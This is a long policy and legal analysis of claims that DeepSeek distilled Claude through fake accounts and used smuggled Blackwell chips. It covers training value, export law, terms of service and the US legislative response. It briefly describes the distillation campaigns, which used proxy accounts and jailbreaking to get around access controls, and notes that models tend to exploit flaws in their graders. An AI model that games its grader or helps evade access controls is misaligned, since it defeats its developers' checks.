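The 150,000 February exchanges would be a negligible share of the data in the first stage of training but could make up a noticeable part of a fine-tuning set. The July exchanges would be more than enough for a whole fine-tuning set, even if DeepSeek discarded most of them, but they came three months after V4's release, so they can only have helped later models. The February figure is the only published count for V4, and it excludes whatever DeepSeek took from GPT, Gemini and Grok.

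### Why a small amount of data can matter

A model learns much more from some tokens than from others. A web page about a hard mathematics problem may give a tidy solution, while a reasoning trace also includes the wrong turns, the checks and the point where the solver notices an error. American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from customers, partly because it is good training material. Lambert thinks the labs' fine-tuning data depends on getting around this, because answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

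Controlled experiments show that a small number of good reasoning traces can improve a model substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on their full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53%, which is one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the same pool gave 37%, so the choice of examples evidently mattered more than the number.

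DeepSeek ran a related experiment for its 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, and another through a long run of reinforcement learning alone. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on the same competition, and the other scored 47%. For a fairly small model, distillation from a strong model worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

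Neither result applies directly to V4. Both student models were much smaller than V4-Pro and had little training in long reasoning, so they had a lot to gain. DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model by January 2025 and could produce as many reasoning traces as its chips allowed. Claude's traces would have helped mainly where Claude was clearly better. In early 2026 its main advantage was in work by AI agents, which Lambert considered the most valuable thing to distil from Claude. Yet Anthropic described DeepSeek as pursuing general reasoning and grading, where it had less to learn, and Moonshot and MiniMax as pursuing agent skills.

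The value of the grading depends on how DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a reinforcement learning run of 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If Claude scored a model's attempts during a run of that size, the 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 3% of them, even if all the exchanges had been grades.

DeepSeek could have got more out of Claude's grades by training its own grader on them, which could then score millions of attempts without further help from Claude. This wouldn't need an enormous amount of data. DeepSeek trained the model that judged R1's helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. Training a grader is the most plausible way for so few exchanges to have had a large effect, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek did it. The grader would also copy Claude's mistakes, and a model trained by reinforcement learning tends to exploit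 its grader's mistakes.

The alleged misuse of customers' data could also matter here. Lambert says finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set, and a lab with a popular chatbot has a huge supply of realistic ones. If DeepSeek passed its users' questions to Claude, it would have got strong answers to questions that its own model needed to handle.

### Lambert's estimates in February and August

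Lambert has given the most detailed public estimates of what the labs gained. On the day of Anthropic's post, he wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were "only scratching the surface" of a substantive experiment and would have a "negligible" effect on V4 or whichever model was trained on them. He guessed that a small team had run the exchanges without much of the company knowing. He took Moonshot's and MiniMax's much larger use more seriously, but did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities.

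He also described the benefits as very uneven. A lab that has not yet built its own training methods for some skill can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the best model. In other cases, distillation may achieve nothing or even make the student model worse, so the number of exchanges doesn't show whether a lab benefited.

In his August post, Lambert replied to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that labs were distilling during reinforcement learning and that this was becoming more important. Lambert disagreed on both points. He wrote that graders give messy results in reinforcement learning and that the strongest American models cost too much to use as graders. He acknowledged that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of something similar, but thought the numbers were so small that DeepSeek was probably starting off an internal model or running a minor experiment.

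Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a lab moves into a new field. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American labs were far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect some physics prompts, get a leading model's answers and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. It would still have to generate more data, filter it, and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. As labs have expanded reinforcement learning, fine-tuning has come to account for less of the final result, so Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important.

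He adds that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one. Teams that build reasoning models in the open, including his own, have struggled to improve their training data by switching to stronger teachers. If the same is true for DeepSeek, it could get much of the benefit from models whose weights anyone can download, and losing access to Claude would hurt it less.

Anthropic's September figures weaken part of Lambert's argument, because his view of DeepSeek rested on how little it had used Claude. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July were nearly as many as the 13 million from MiniMax that he had taken seriously in February. At his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's total is 121 to 303 billion tokens. His estimate for V4 still looks reasonable, but it can't be extended to later models.

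The NSA, CISA and FBI also contradict Lambert about Moonshot's Kimi K3. He thought Claude Fable 5 had probably come out too late to influence K3, but the agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train it. Without dates for either the exchanges or K3's training, outsiders can't tell who is right.

Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test of how much Claude's outputs helped DeepSeek. In October Anthropic reported early results showing that distillers had 90% to 99% less data to harvest and extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to EconoTimes. If Claude's outputs were essential to DeepSeek, the company's next models ought to fall further behind the American ones. The test won't be conclusive, because DeepSeek could distil other models instead and its chip supply may change at the same time.

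### How the claim grew in retelling

By April, some commentators were attributing far more distillation to DeepSeek than Anthropic had. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations when V4 came out, CFR fellow Michael Horowitz wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of creating over 24,000 fake accounts and conducting more than 16 million interactions with Claude. Those were Anthropic's totals for three labs, so Horowitz overstated DeepSeek's share more than a hundredfold. He also attributed the accusation to OpenAI, whose complaint was about its own models.

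The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's post opened with the total and listed DeepSeek first among the labs. It can also make other claims look more plausible. In the same article, McGuire wrote that distilling American models saved DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in research and development. He gave no calculation. For DeepSeek to save even $100 million, each of its 150,000 exchanges would have had to replace about $670 worth of research. If DeepSeek had made all 16 million exchanges, the figure would be about $6, which sounds believable. McGuire may have been counting distillation from other American models or undetected exchanges, but there are no public figures for either.

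The three agencies also inferred importance from quantity. They wrote that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicated that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. The scale shows that the companies thought the outputs worth having, but not that their models would have been much worse without them. The agencies gave no estimate of the difference.

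They also called DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure is V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data, so it misleads only people who take it for the whole cost of the model.

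Adding what DeepSeek paid for American outputs would probably change the total very little. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million output tokens, 1.5 billion tokens would cost about $22,500. The agencies presumably meant what American companies spent to build models that could give such answers. That sum is much larger, but DeepSeek would have had to spend a comparable amount only if it could not have reached similar results using its own research, published work or freely available models.

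## Which rules the alleged conduct would break

If DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, as the official told Reuters, somebody almost certainly broke American export law, though not necessarily DeepSeek. If it rented them outside China, that was probably legal at the time. It is less clear whether the conduct Anthropic alleges was illegal. Opening false accounts breaks a company's terms of service, but no court appears to have ruled on whether distilling a model through them also breaks the law.

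### Who can be liable for a smuggled chip

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's processors, but BIS claims authority over the chips worldwide because making them depends on American technology. American export rules can therefore require a licence for the first sale, for a later shipment between two foreign countries (a reexport), and for a transfer within one foreign country.

The law covers anyone who ships a chip without a required licence and anyone who knowingly helps. General Prohibition Ten also forbids people to buy, store or use an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in supplying it. DeepSeek could therefore be liable for knowingly using smuggled Blackwells even if it had no part in the smuggling. BIS took a similar view of Chinese chips in May 2025, when it warned that merely using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate the controls and lead to fines or imprisonment,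 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

"Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid liability by ignoring obvious warnings. BIS can fine an exporter who didn't mean to break the rules. The maximum fine is a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 2,000 Blackwells at $70,000 each, that would be $280 million. To get a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

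DeepSeek could have got the use of Blackwells in four main ways, and the law in February 2026 treated them differently.

| Route | Rule in February 2026 | Who could be liable | What the government must prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone shipped the chips to China without a licence | Licence required, and BIS presumed it would refuse | The shipper and its helpers; DeepSeek, if it knew | The chips reached China without a licence; for helpers and DeepSeek, knowledge |
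| A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary bought them | Licence required according to BIS, but the rules had become unclear | The seller; the subsidiary, if it knew | The buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese; for a crime, that the defendant knew a licence was required |
| A Chinese lab rented them in another country | No licence for ordinary rental | Normally nobody | That the rental concealed a sale, or that the supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
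| Someone sold them lawfully abroad and they later went to China | Licence required for the later shipment | Whoever moved them; the first seller only if it knew; DeepSeek, if it knew | The later shipment, and what each party knew at the time |

### Chips that entered China

The presumption of refusal still applied to Blackwells in February 2026, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had relaxed it only for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

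In The Information's story about DeepSeek, servers passed inspection in another country before going to China, which is the last route in the table. The seller might have done nothing wrong. But if the first buyer already planned to send the servers to China, the original export was also unlawful, and the seller's liability would depend on what it knew or chose to ignore.

Trade statistics suggest that this route is busy. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's figures for server exports to China with China's figures for server imports from Taiwan. By value, China reports 75 times as much as Taiwan does. Much of the gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only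 in China's figures. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server.

Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of these machines contain restricted chips, and they are probably right. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and an average price can't show which chip a particular machine contains. The figures don't include the buyers' names, so they could support a case against DeepSeek only alongside shipping records, serial numbers or witnesses. DePue's fingerprint could help prove which kind of chip DeepSeek used, but not that the chip was in China.

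Proving that DeepSeek knew would be fairly easy if the chips were in its own data centre. The ban on Blackwells was public, and a company with thousands of them in Inner Mongolia could hardly have believed that the US government had licensed the shipment. The case against DeepSeek would be harder to make if it had rented the chips from another company inside China. That company would be in the same position as any buyer of smuggled chips, but to charge DeepSeek, prosecutors would have to argue that sending work to another company's server counts as "using" it.

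### The gap for overseas subsidiaries

Since late 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore or Malaysia. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could buy Blackwells through a subsidiary abroad.

By June 2026, administration officials worried that a loophole had let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports that companies such as Alibaba could buy servers without a licence through subsidiaries in most countries outside China. The loophole appeared after the administration changed its approach to the export rules in May 2025, although the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers technically remained.

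The confusion probably goes back to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule replaced the earlier requirements with a worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it left the text in the regulations. Exporters then had to work out whether the older, narrower requirement applied again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, says there was "a lack of clarity" about which parts still applied.

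BIS issued guidance in June 2026 that was meant to close the gap. BIS can use guidance to explain how it reads a rule, but not to make an earlier lawful sale unlawful. If the requirement was in force throughout, as BIS maintains, the sellers broke it and BIS could try to fine them, though they would argue that BIS had not given them fair notice. A criminal case would be harder still, because a seller who reasonably concluded that the sale needed no licence would not have broken the law wilfully.

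In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its Entity List restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension made little difference to DeepSeek, which was not on the list in February 2026. The published accounts of DeepSeek's chips also don't mention a purchase by an overseas subsidiary.

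### Rented chips before November 2026

BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) infers that data centres could lawfully give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips required a licence. In one exception, BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for weapons or military intelligence purposes on behalf of Chinese customers.

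Legally renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies became a large business. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of the chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In August 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an American agency was still working out how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

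### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will judge each application on its merits, so the rule restricts these rentals without banning them.

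The duty to get a licence falls on the supplier or the data centre, not the lab that rents the chips. It can also arise after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys Blackwells for local customers and later rents a large number to DeepSeek, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. Total processing performance, which the H200 rule also uses, is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest result. A Blackwell in a GB200 system can do about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

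2,500 × 16 = 40,000 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

The B300 scores about 60,000 because it is faster with four-bit numbers, so 200 of them would reach the threshold, compared with about 760 H200s. DePue's estimates for V4-Pro range from 750 to 6,000 Blackwells, so a data centre that rented DeepSeek enough chips for a similar run today would need a licence even at the lowest estimate.

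A lab might try to stay under the threshold by renting 150 chips in each of several places. But the rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, so spreading one across several sites would normally link them. Answering users' questions or generating attempts for reinforcement learning is easier to divide, and a lab could do either on small, largely separate clusters.

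The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The licence requirement targets the route The Information described by letting BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave.

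Two exceptions still allow Chinese companies some use of restricted chips. The remote-access requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre's operator would have to know what its tenant was running to tell whether the exception applied. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, since the chips never leave the country.

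Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The rule can't retroactively outlaw a rental that ended with V4's release in April. But if DeepSeek is still renting that many Blackwells from the same supplier, the supplier must now apply for a licence.

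The rule's implications for past arrangements are disputed. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. The dispute may stem from one sentence in the rule's background section, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and states that a licence is already required to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China. If "for" covers a data centre that an independent operator builds mainly to serve one Chinese tenant, some past exports may have been violations.

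Operators have a good answer, because they bought the chips for themselves and BIS had said twice that renting out computing power was outside the controls. BIS would also have had less need for a new rule if the old one already covered them. But the argument matters most to chip sellers and data centres. Even if BIS won the argument, DeepSeek would be liable only if it had known that the supply was unlawful, which would be hard to show while BIS's published opinions suggested the opposite.

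### What it means to break Anthropic's terms

The conduct Anthropic describes would break its terms of service in at least two ways. The terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic does not serve Chinese companies at all. Terms of service are a contract, so breaking them isn't a crime in itself. Anthropic can close the accounts, and it can sue for compensation or ask a court to order the customer to stop.

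Anthropic would still find it difficult to win a case against DeepSeek. Resellers opened many of the accounts, so Anthropic would have to show that DeepSeek's own staff had accepted the terms or that the resellers were acting for DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular researchers, and producing those records would help. It would also have to prove its losses. At list price, the 1.5 billion tokens estimated for DeepSeek's early exchanges would have cost about $22,500, and somebody presumably paid for them. Anthropic mainly objects that the answers helped a competitor, but nobody has measured how much they helped. Even if Anthropic won in an American court, it would have trouble collecting the judgment because DeepSeek's assets are mostly in China.

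### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access. He was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, an ordinary Claude customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract but does not violate the Act.

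Anthropic did not allow DeepSeek to have an account. The more useful precedent for Anthropic is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). A federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook formally demanded that it stop and blocked its internet addresses. The court also said that breaking terms of use would not be enough by itself. Opening new accounts whenever Anthropic bans the old ones looks similar, but the proxy services opened them, so prosecutors would need to show that DeepSeek directed this or at least knew about it.

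Wire fraud, using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception, may fit the accusation better. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a contractor and his company that had lied to win painting contracts, even though they did the work. Using a false identity could therefore be fraud even if DeepSeek paid Anthropic's full price. But the law protects only money and property, and it's unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as either.

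### Trade secrets and copyright

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's weights surely qualify, but nobody says DeepSeek took them. Claude's answers are harder to call secret, since Anthropic sells them to millions of people. The law also allows reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it, but it doesn't allow obtaining a secret by misrepresentation.

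The number of answers collected might matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be an improper way to obtain the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But 150,000 answers don't reproduce Claude the way a large enough collection of quotes reproduces much of a database. Anthropic would have a better case if DeepSeek had extracted reasoning that Anthropic normally hides. The prompts Anthropic described in February instead asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is closer to asking for an ordinary explanation.

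Anthropic has even less recourse under copyright law. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, so text that Claude writes by itself probably has none. Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights it has in Claude's answers. The dispute therefore differs from *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a judge ruled in 2025 that Ross, a start-up, had infringed copyright by training a competing legal search tool on Westlaw's human-written case summaries. Ross appealed the ruling.

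### Why export controls did not cover Claude's answers

Sending someone the source code of a controlled program can count as an export, but letting them use the program on an American server generally doesn't. Wiley describes BIS's long-standing position that there is no export if the foreign user can't download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. Claude processed DeepSeek's prompts on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, and returned text. An answer that contained controlled technical information, such as how to make certain weapons, could count as an export, but Anthropic did not accuse DeepSeek of seeking such information.

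The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the closest the United States came to controlling models themselves. It required licences to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced that requirement, and the November rule removed it. Enforcement would have made little difference to distillation, because a lab that distils Claude never receives the model's weights.

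The government can still penalise a lab for distillation without winning a case in court. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that officials could put DeepSeek on the Entity List or impose sanctions under emergency economic powers, and that such decisions often rest on evidence the public never sees. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would include both options in a law specifically about distillation. To impose either penalty, officials would have to find that DeepSeek threatened American security or foreign policy, but not that it had broken a law by collecting Claude's answers.

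## How Washington used the two claims

Washington made much more official use of the distillation claim than of the Blackwell claim, even though the Blackwell claim came from the administration itself. Within ten days in April 2026, the distillation claim appeared in a House bill, a White House memo and a State Department cable. Congress worked on chip bills all year, but several predated the Blackwell claim, and their supporters usually talked about smuggling in general or, from November, about one company in Singapore.

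The main exception is *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the House Select Committee on China's April report, which covered both DeepSeek's reported Blackwells and the trade in access to American models. Its recommendations included the MATCH Act, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The bill would ban sales of the most essential chipmaking machines to China, but it would not directly address distillation or smuggled Blackwells.

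### The committee votes of 22 April

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists 22 measures that members approved that day, most of them about export controls. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act passed 43 to 0, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act 43 to 1, and the MATCH Act 36 to 8. All three still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

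Only the Model Theft Act used the distillation claim. Its sponsor, the Republican Bill Huizenga, had also asked about DeepSeek's Blackwells at the hearing on 24 February, but his bill concerns only distillation. The version he introduced on 15 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), does not name any company or chip in its findings and definitions.

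The bill targets "model extraction attacks", meaning the unauthorised use of a closed American model to train or improve another one. The user must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. A foreign lab using its real name could therefore commit an "attack" just by breaking those terms. A lab that keeps to the owner's terms is exempt.

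Officials could infer the user's intent from the volume, timing and coordination of the queries, from their focus on particular capabilities, or from the use of several accounts together. Anthropic had described much the same signs in February. The resemblance suggests the drafters had Anthropic's accusation in mind, though the bill doesn't cite it.

The bill also covers foreign companies that knowingly supply accounts to users an American developer excludes because of their location, so the government could punish resellers as well as labs. It applies only to foreign companies, so it would not penalize xAI for distilling OpenAI's models.

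If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and another 30 to report to Congress. It would publish a list of the attackers, and the president could freeze their assets in the United States. The committee of officials that manages the Entity List would have to vote on adding companies to it.

That compulsory vote would not cover the conduct Anthropic reported in February. As introduced, the bill requires a vote only on companies that carry out or help with attacks after the government has finished its first assessment. DeepSeek's earlier exchanges with Claude could still expose it to sanctions, and BIS could list it under existing powers.

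The government would also have to assess the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. Just Security considers this assessment important because the public evidence doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab. The assessment could supply some of what the February accusations lacked if officials examined the labs' models as well as counting their exchanges.

The committee's only amendment moved nearly all the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department, according to IAPS. Industry groups worried about the work the bill might create for cloud companies. But no member voted against it, perhaps because American companies would lose few sales. Under the MATCH Act, by contrast, makers of chip tools would lose a large market. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the White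 House and industry had raised concerns about new limits on such tools. Members had also scaled back some of the broader restrictions before the vote, according to Lokmat Times' *US House panel clears 20 measures to curb China’s chip ambitions*.

Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, gave a reason for the MATCH Act unrelated to either claim. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), he said China couldn't make its own advanced chips without the machines and probably wouldn't be able to for years.

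The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report breaches of export controls and protect them from retaliation. It could help in a case like DeepSeek's, where the only evidence about the chips' location comes from anonymous sources. According to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the bill's sponsors introduced it on 28 November 2025, before even The Information's story about DeepSeek's Blackwells, so the February 2026 claims cannot have inspired it.

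Two other votes that day show that the committee had mixed views on selling chips. It voted 37 to 7 for a bill to help American companies export AI systems and hardware worldwide, and 43 to 0 to have the State Department's intelligence bureau report on how well the chip controls on China were working.

### The White House memo and the State Department cable

On 23 April, the day after the votes, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on distillation, known as NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments. The memo states that the government has information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, based mainly in China, to distil American models. In another passage, quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and on jailbreaking.

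The number of accounts is consistent with the roughly 24,000 that Anthropic had reported, but Kratsios did not name any companies or say where the government's information came from. Defense One (2026) and O'Brien's Associated Press article, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026), supplied the names by recalling the February accusations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The memo thus endorsed the general accusation against Chinese labs without confirming what Anthropic had said about DeepSeek.

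Kratsios promised to tell American AI companies what the government knew about the campaigns, including who was behind them, and to help the companies coordinate their defences. He said the government would also work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable, but didn't commit to any particular penalty.

The memo does not discuss chips, an omission IAPS criticized in May, even though a senior official in the same administration had told Reuters two months before the memo that DeepSeek was using both banned chips and American models' outputs. DeepSeek released V4, the model in question, the day after the memo. Nothing on record explains the omission. The memo may have left out chips because the Commerce Department handles them and Kratsios's office does not. The administration may also have been unwilling to put an intelligence claim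 in a public document, or to raise a second dispute with Beijing just before a summit.

On 24 April the State Department reportedly instructed American diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. Anthropic had named the same three labs, so the reported instructions are the clearest case of the government acting on the distillation accusation, though they do not concern the Blackwell chips.

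In another memorandum in June, the White House told senior officials, including the defence secretary and the director of the NSA, to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models. GovExec (2026) reported that distillation was one of the concerns behind it. By then the administration could cite its own April accusation instead of Anthropic's.

### What American labs may tell one another

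A reseller that Anthropic bans can keep using OpenAI's or Google's models unless those companies also recognise it. The companies could find it sooner by sharing details such as suspicious addresses, payment patterns and how a network disguises itself. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought coordination among the labs could help.

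The companies could already share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a court usually judges an exchange of information by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Just Security's analysis concludes that a narrow exchange of security data would probably pass this test. The companies' lawyers would still have to consider each case, which takes time, while the accounts used for distillation change every few days.

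In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information, and Congress put a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, the analysis author's organisation, asked the two agencies to remove the doubt about distillation with a statement like the 2014 one. Kratsios had promised to help companies coordinate, but a White House memo can't change antitrust law. The Model Theft Act would let companies report attacks to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it wouldn't protect them when they talk to one another.

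### The Beijing summit, the H200 and the Entity List

The April measures came just before President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May to meet Xi Jinping. The Next Web noted the timing when the memo came out, and Chan said Trump might not want to "rock the boat". Trump also invited Jensen Huang to travel with him, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

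Around the time of the summit, the administration approved sales of H200 chips to China. McGuire had argued in February that China could not be trusted with H200s because its leading labs were breaking the rules on Blackwells. The approvals went against his argument, but they don't show that officials disbelieved the Blackwell claim. Officials may have believed it and still thought, as Sacks did, that selling older chips would hold back Huawei, or they may have valued the sales as part of a trade truce.

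The approvals had little effect at first, and very few H200s had reached China by July. In December Washington was still deciding on H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

In June the administration reportedly chose not to put DeepSeek on the Entity List. Both claims had been public for months, and IAPS had recommended considering a listing for labs that distilled American models. The government probably didn't doubt the distillation claim, because the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek of it by name in September.

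There were practical reasons to hesitate before adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. Just Security pointed out that a listing would require American cloud providers and other businesses to screen their dealings with DeepSeek and its affiliates. It might also achieve less than its supporters hoped. Zhipu was already on the list when it released an open-weight model that could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, according to a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China.

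Relations with China may have counted for more. In November, Trump discussed a similar decision, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). His remarks show that he considered diplomacy a respectable reason for going slowly on chip enforcement, though they don't prove that the administration spared DeepSeek for the same reason.

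### The bills and the annual defence bill

Most of the chip bills had their best chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures that might not pass alone. By July legislators were moving to add three bills on exports to China. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

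By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Mollenkamp reported in November that a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern and require chips to have security features that could reveal whether they had been diverted.

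On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that Scott's was the last approval supporters needed to attach three of them to the defence bill. Congress had not yet released that bill's final text, and none of the six bills below had become law.

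| Bill | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | House committee approved it 42–2 in January; Scott agreed to attach it to the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote access | The House passed it; three House chairmen wanted it in the defence bill |
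| Chip Security Act | Make it easier to detect diverted chips | House committee approved it in March; the chairmen wanted it in the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Ban sales of key chipmaking machines to China and press allies to do the same | House committee approved it 36–8 in April; the chairmen wanted it in the defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward and protect whistleblowers | House committee approved it 43–1 in April |
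| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify and punish foreign distillers | House committee approved it 43–0 in April; Huizenga tried to attach it to a larger bill in June |

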